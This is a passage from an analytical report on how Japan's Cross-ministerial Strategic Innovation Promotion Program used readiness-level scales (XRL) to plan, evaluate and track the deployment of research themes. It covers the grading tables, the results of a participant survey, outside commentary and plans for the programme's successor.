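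In the third step, the theme made a single sheet for each topic, listing the definition of a level, the state to reach, the activities needed and the indicator. Researchers update their progress every year. In the fourth step, the theme built the sheets into its deployment plan so that managers could compare progress with the plan, look for the reasons for any shortfall and decide what to do next.

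EY reported that discussions used to focus on whether the research had met its technical goals, without a shared idea of what those goals were for. It said researchers now use the sheets to explain where their work stands and how it contributes to a change in society. These benefits of a common form are plausible, but EY provided no survey of the researchers, no comparison with the period before the sheets and no example of a decision that the sheets had changed. It also didn't measure whether any technology had reached users sooner.

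EY's role in the theme is unclear. The Japan Science and Technology Agency hosts the report on its website, but EY did not disclose in the report whether it had designed the sheets, advised the theme or studied it from outside. EY's praise is not an independent assessment, because it presented the theme's work as an example of the "visionary approach", a method that EY promotes in its publications.

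EY wanted SIP to judge the quality of the process as well as the results, because the market often fails to reward low-carbon technology. Process quality includes how well a theme works with ministries and plans concrete steps towards a business. The theme's version of the scales does not yet assess process quality. EY also cautioned that other themes might struggle to adopt the method, because it depends on a picture of the future and some of them cannot easily define the social problem they address.

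## Were themes judged on the scales, and has the path to deployment improved?

Evaluators checked whether the themes were using the scales, but the published criteria gave no points for reaching a particular level. The Cabinet Office had been inconsistent from the start about what the levels were for. In September 2022, it described them as targets for SIP's own research topics, benchmarks for related work elsewhere and a communication tool for everyone involved. By February 2023, its guidance described them as basically a measure of progress and warned against treating any level as a commitment.

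These positions are compatible in that a team can aim for BRL 7 without promising to reach it, but they conflict once money depends on the result. Under the September 2022 plan, 80% of the budget would be a steady base and evaluations would decide the other 20%. Researchers and directors assess their own progress before each evaluation. If a higher level meant more money, they would have a reason to overstate their level, and a ministry could no longer rely on that level to decide when to help.

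### How a theme got its grade

The Governing Board adopted the evaluation guidelines in December 2022, between the two papers, and amended them in October 2024. Under the Cabinet Office's guidelines, outside experts peer-review each theme every year. The research promotion agency picks the experts, and the Governing Board approves them. A programme supervision team attends the review and reports to an evaluation committee, which grades the theme as a whole.

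The Cabinet Office explained the scoring in slides for the disaster theme in January 2026. Peer reviewers give up to 5 points on each of six criteria, and five of these count double, so the maximum is 55. The committee uses its own 160-point scale, on which a theme needs 144 points for an S, 128 for an A+, 96 (60% of the maximum) for an A and 64 for an A-, with B and C below that.

For the mid-term evaluation in fiscal 2025, the Governing Board added a user review and the stage gate. In the user review, experts look at planned outcomes instead of research topics. One planned outcome in the disaster theme is for the Self-Defense Forces, police and fire services to adopt its information-sharing systems as official equipment. The experts judge the plan for deployment by the end of SIP and the strategy for wider use afterwards. The stage gate committee then combines the two reviews.

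| User review | Peer review: A or better | Peer review: A- or worse |
|---|---|---|
| A: plan and later strategy both convincing | Continue in SIP or speed up with other funding | Continue only with a sound catch-up plan |
| B or C: one of them doubtful | Continue, with conditions on the deployment plan | Continue only with a sound catch-up plan and the same conditions |
| D: both doubtful | Stop, unless the programme director decides otherwise | Stop, unless the programme director decides otherwise |

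Excellent research could thus lose its funding if nobody had a believable plan for using it. This was a stronger push towards deployment than anything in the guidance on XRL, and it depended mainly on naming a user and a plan. The scales or the five viewpoints came into the process at these points:

- **Strategy and roadmap (A-3).** The committee asks whether the roadmap is clear from all five viewpoints and whether the theme uses readiness levels to make progress visible.
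- **Goals of research topics (A-4).** Peer reviewers and the committee treat the use of readiness levels as compulsory.
- **Work towards deployment (A-6).** They check whether the strategies for business, rules, acceptance and people are on schedule.
- **Expected effects (A-7).** They look for a clear path to deployment from the five viewpoints.
- **User review.** Under one of its 19 items, teams describe how they will raise the levels for business, rules, acceptance and people.

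None of these criteria sets a minimum level. A theme meets the requirement by recording its level and tracking its progress properly, whether it is at BRL 3 or BRL 7. The health care theme went further by planning thresholds for the third-year review.

Readiness levels probably had only a small direct effect on grades. The committee uses 17 criteria. If it weights them as the peer reviewers do, with the two "other" items counting half as much as the rest, the maximum score is exactly 160. A-3 and A-4 would then be worth 10 points each, and the use of readiness levels is only part of what each criterion covers.

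### Grades and comments

The Cabinet Office published the fiscal 2024 grades in February 2025, and the Cabinet Office's mid-term evaluation followed a year later.

| Theme | Fiscal 2024 | Mid-term, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Food supply | A | A |
| Health care | A+ | A+ |
| Inclusive communities | A | A |
| Learning and working after the pandemic | A | A |
| Ocean security | A+ | S |
| Smart energy | A | A |
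| Circular economy | S | A+ |
| Disaster response | A+ | A |
| Infrastructure | A | A |
| Mobility | A | A |
| Robots that work with people | A- | A+ |
| Virtual economy | A | A |
| Quantum technology | A | A |
| Businesses from new materials | A | A+ |

Because the grades also cover ambition, management and cooperation, they are a poor measure of what the scales achieved. Some grades are also hard to interpret. The committee gave its only mid-term S to ocean security, but noted that secret technical information made the theme hard to evaluate accurately. The robotics theme rose two grades, but the committee complained for the third year in a row that the theme's peer reviewers had marked it partly on expectations.

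The written comments are more useful. In fiscal 2024, the committee noted that the virtual economy theme used XRL to track the progress of its topics, and that the materials theme had used XRL in its work with start-ups and made concrete progress. Both themes received an A. By the mid-term evaluation, the start-ups in the materials theme had raised more outside money than SIP had invested in them. But the virtual economy theme still lacked a strong reason for anyone to deploy its technologies, and its topics were too separate for their results to spread. The committee told it to concentrate on fewer topics and find companies to take over the work. BRL starts from a customer's problem, so one would expect careful tracking to have exposed this weakness before the third year.

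The quantum team was working on all five indicators, by which the committee presumably meant the five scales. But the committee could no longer clearly see SIP's role among Japan's other, heavily funded quantum programmes. The scales measure a theme's own progress, so a team could score well on all five and still duplicate someone else's work.

For robotics, the committee accepted that the TRL was high but considered policy action essential for deployment. It asked those running the theme to report the specific obstacles, including insurance law, intellectual property, supply chains and training. Five separate scales should make this sort of imbalance visible. However, the committee named only TRL in its comment, so it may have reached this view without the other scales.

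Other themes had similar gaps. The committee asked the health care theme to explain within two years how it would govern its data and what deployment would look like after SIP. It wanted the mobility theme to propose ways to keep services going, such as public funding, and to work towards national guidelines instead of holding trials in one municipality after another.

Across SIP, most planned outcomes had an identified user and someone to deploy them by the end of the programme. Plans for afterwards were much weaker. Some outcomes had a reasonable scenario, but many still had no settled strategy for wider adoption. On SIP's scales, such a strategy belongs to the handover stage, so many outcomes had two years left to finish the step on which the whole design depends.

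There were signs of practical progress. The disaster theme put some results to use ahead of schedule after the Noto Peninsula earthquake, although the earthquake explains the timing better than any readiness level does. At the stage gate, the inclusive communities theme moved its work on banking for older people to other funding, sped up a support project for mothers and stopped some topics. The food theme moved its food analysis system to BRIDGE. The Governing Board then voted in writing on revised plans for at least ten themes, with voting ending on 4 June 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *ガバニングボード（第166回）議事要旨* (2026). The reviews changed what the themes did, but neither the Governing Board nor the committee separated the influence of XRL from that of the user review.

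### What participants thought of XRL

Besides grading the themes, the Cabinet Office reviewed SIP's own rules. To keep this review objective, it set up a working group separate from the Governing Board, with members from inside and outside SIP. One member, Yasuo Kitaoka of Osaka University, had also belonged to the subcommittee on the scales. The group relied on a survey of participants and interviews, some with outsiders from business and universities.

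The survey ran from 21 November 2025 to 23 January 2026, and the Cabinet Office reported the results in March. It received 166 responses: 56 from research leaders, 26 from sub-directors, 20 from research promotion agencies, 18 from Cabinet Office staff assigned to themes, 12 from programme directors, 11 from ministries, 10 from project managers and 13 from others. The table leaves out people who had no view on an item.

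| Item | Respondents with a view | "Appropriate" | "Appropriate" or "fairly appropriate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | 138 | 54% | 96% |
| Follow-up after SIP | 133 | 55% | 93% |
| Relations with ministries | 115 | 43% | 93% |
| Management structure | 120 | 49% | 91% |
| **Operation of XRL** | **130** | **32%** | **87%** |
| Choice and revision of themes | 90 | 32% | 86% |
| Budget | 95 | 45% | 85% |
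| Working groups on deployment and data | 89 | 30% | 82% |
| Length of projects | 132 | 38% | 81% |
| Evaluation | 131 | 29% | 79% |
| Matching funds from companies | 117 | 22% | 66% |

XRL came fifth out of 11 items, with 113 people in favour, 17 against and 12 who did not know. Support was lukewarm, as 55% chose "fairly appropriate", a higher share than for any other item. The Cabinet Office listed XRL among the items with relatively many negative answers. Participants were less satisfied with evaluation, especially the user review, which 40% to 50% of respondents judged unfavourably.

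At least 153 of the 166 respondents had a role in running, funding or carrying out SIP. The survey had no category for customers, residents or companies that might take over a result, although these are the people BRL and SRL are about. Many respondents also depended on SIP for money or worked for the office that ran the survey. Their answers still have some value, because they have to use the scales and were willing to criticise other parts of the programme.

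But the survey was about whether the planning and progress checks with XRL were appropriate. A research leader can find the roadmap clear and the forms reasonable even if the ministry concerned has not yet changed a regulation. To find out whether deployment had become faster, the Cabinet Office would need to compare how long similar projects with and without the scales took to reach their first regular users. Under its guidelines, a follow-up evaluation of the whole system takes place only if necessary, normally three years after a phase ends, which would be around 2031 for phase three.

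One respondent made the most specific complaint, that different consortia sometimes understood the same level differently, and asked for more detailed definitions and examples. The Cabinet Office promised to consider grouping themes by type, sharing examples and giving more advice. It also wanted to remind people that XRL was not for evaluation. This was three years after the guidance, and reviewers were treating the use of the levels as compulsory. By contrast, EY proposed an evaluation of process quality that would be based on XRL.

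In June 2023, the Cabinet Office's *社会実装に向けた戦略に係るワーキンググループ（WG）の進め方の概要* (2023) had already listed poor understanding of the scales as a problem, along with themes that had not settled or shared suitable definitions. The remedies then were recorded briefings and an exchange of ideas on using XRL. Nearly three years later, the Cabinet Office was again offering examples and explanations, so the first round evidently hadn't been enough. Poor understanding is a more serious weakness than the 13% of unfavourable answers, because the scales' main purpose is to give people a common language.

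### Views from outside

Commentators outside SIP have explained the scales and sometimes welcomed them, but have not measured their effect. In *【1分解説】X Readiness Level（XRL）とは？*, an explainer for the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, Tamura (2024) hoped that XRL would help, but phase three was only a year old and there were no results to cite.

Hideaki Shiroyama, a professor at the University of Tokyo, examined SIP more closely in a chapter of *社会課題対応のための科学技術政策システムの再構築* (2024), published by the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research. He argued that programmes of this kind need measurable goals and enough flexibility to change them. SIP's guidance on XRL is meant to provide both. His main concern was coordination. SIP runs separately from the ministries' own research programmes and relies on directors from outside government, whereas the European Union's comparable missions are coordinated by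 officials from the departments responsible for each field. Shiroyama wanted Japan's ministries to have a visible stake in the work, because there are limits to what the Cabinet Office can achieve from the centre.

This helps explain the comment on robotics. A director may see from a low GRL that a law is in the way, but only a ministry can start changing it. Shiroyama's account of driverless vehicles also suggests that rules can change without a governance scale. From 2014, years before anyone in SIP used GRL, the government regularly updated a national roadmap for transport technology in step with changes to traffic law, and he considered this important for making SIP's research effective.

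Cabinet Office officials had anticipated this issue, asking in draft questions for a hearing on SIP how early the ministries that make the rules would be involved. In March 2026, the system review recommended that the next programme involve them during the preliminary studies.

### Plans for the next SIP

According to the same review, the Cabinet Office also planned to replace annual evaluations with continuous support in SIP's successor, and to keep budgets fixed until the mid-term evaluation, when they could change substantially. Projects would last three to five years, and teams would include people with deployment experience from the start. One programme director wanted to go further and require every topic led by an academic to have a second leader in charge of deployment, who could act on a low BRL recorded in the roadmap.

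The future of XRL is less clear. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office set up a study group on the next SIP. Its agenda covered target fields, links with national security, types of deployment, what should follow SIP funding and how to divide the budget, but did not mention XRL by name. The group was due to meet in September, October and November, and the Governing Board was to choose candidate themes in December. In the Cabinet Office's July summary of the innovation strategy, the deadline was slightly later, at the end of fiscal 2026. The scales could still return under "types of deployment", which would fit the March promise to group themes by type.
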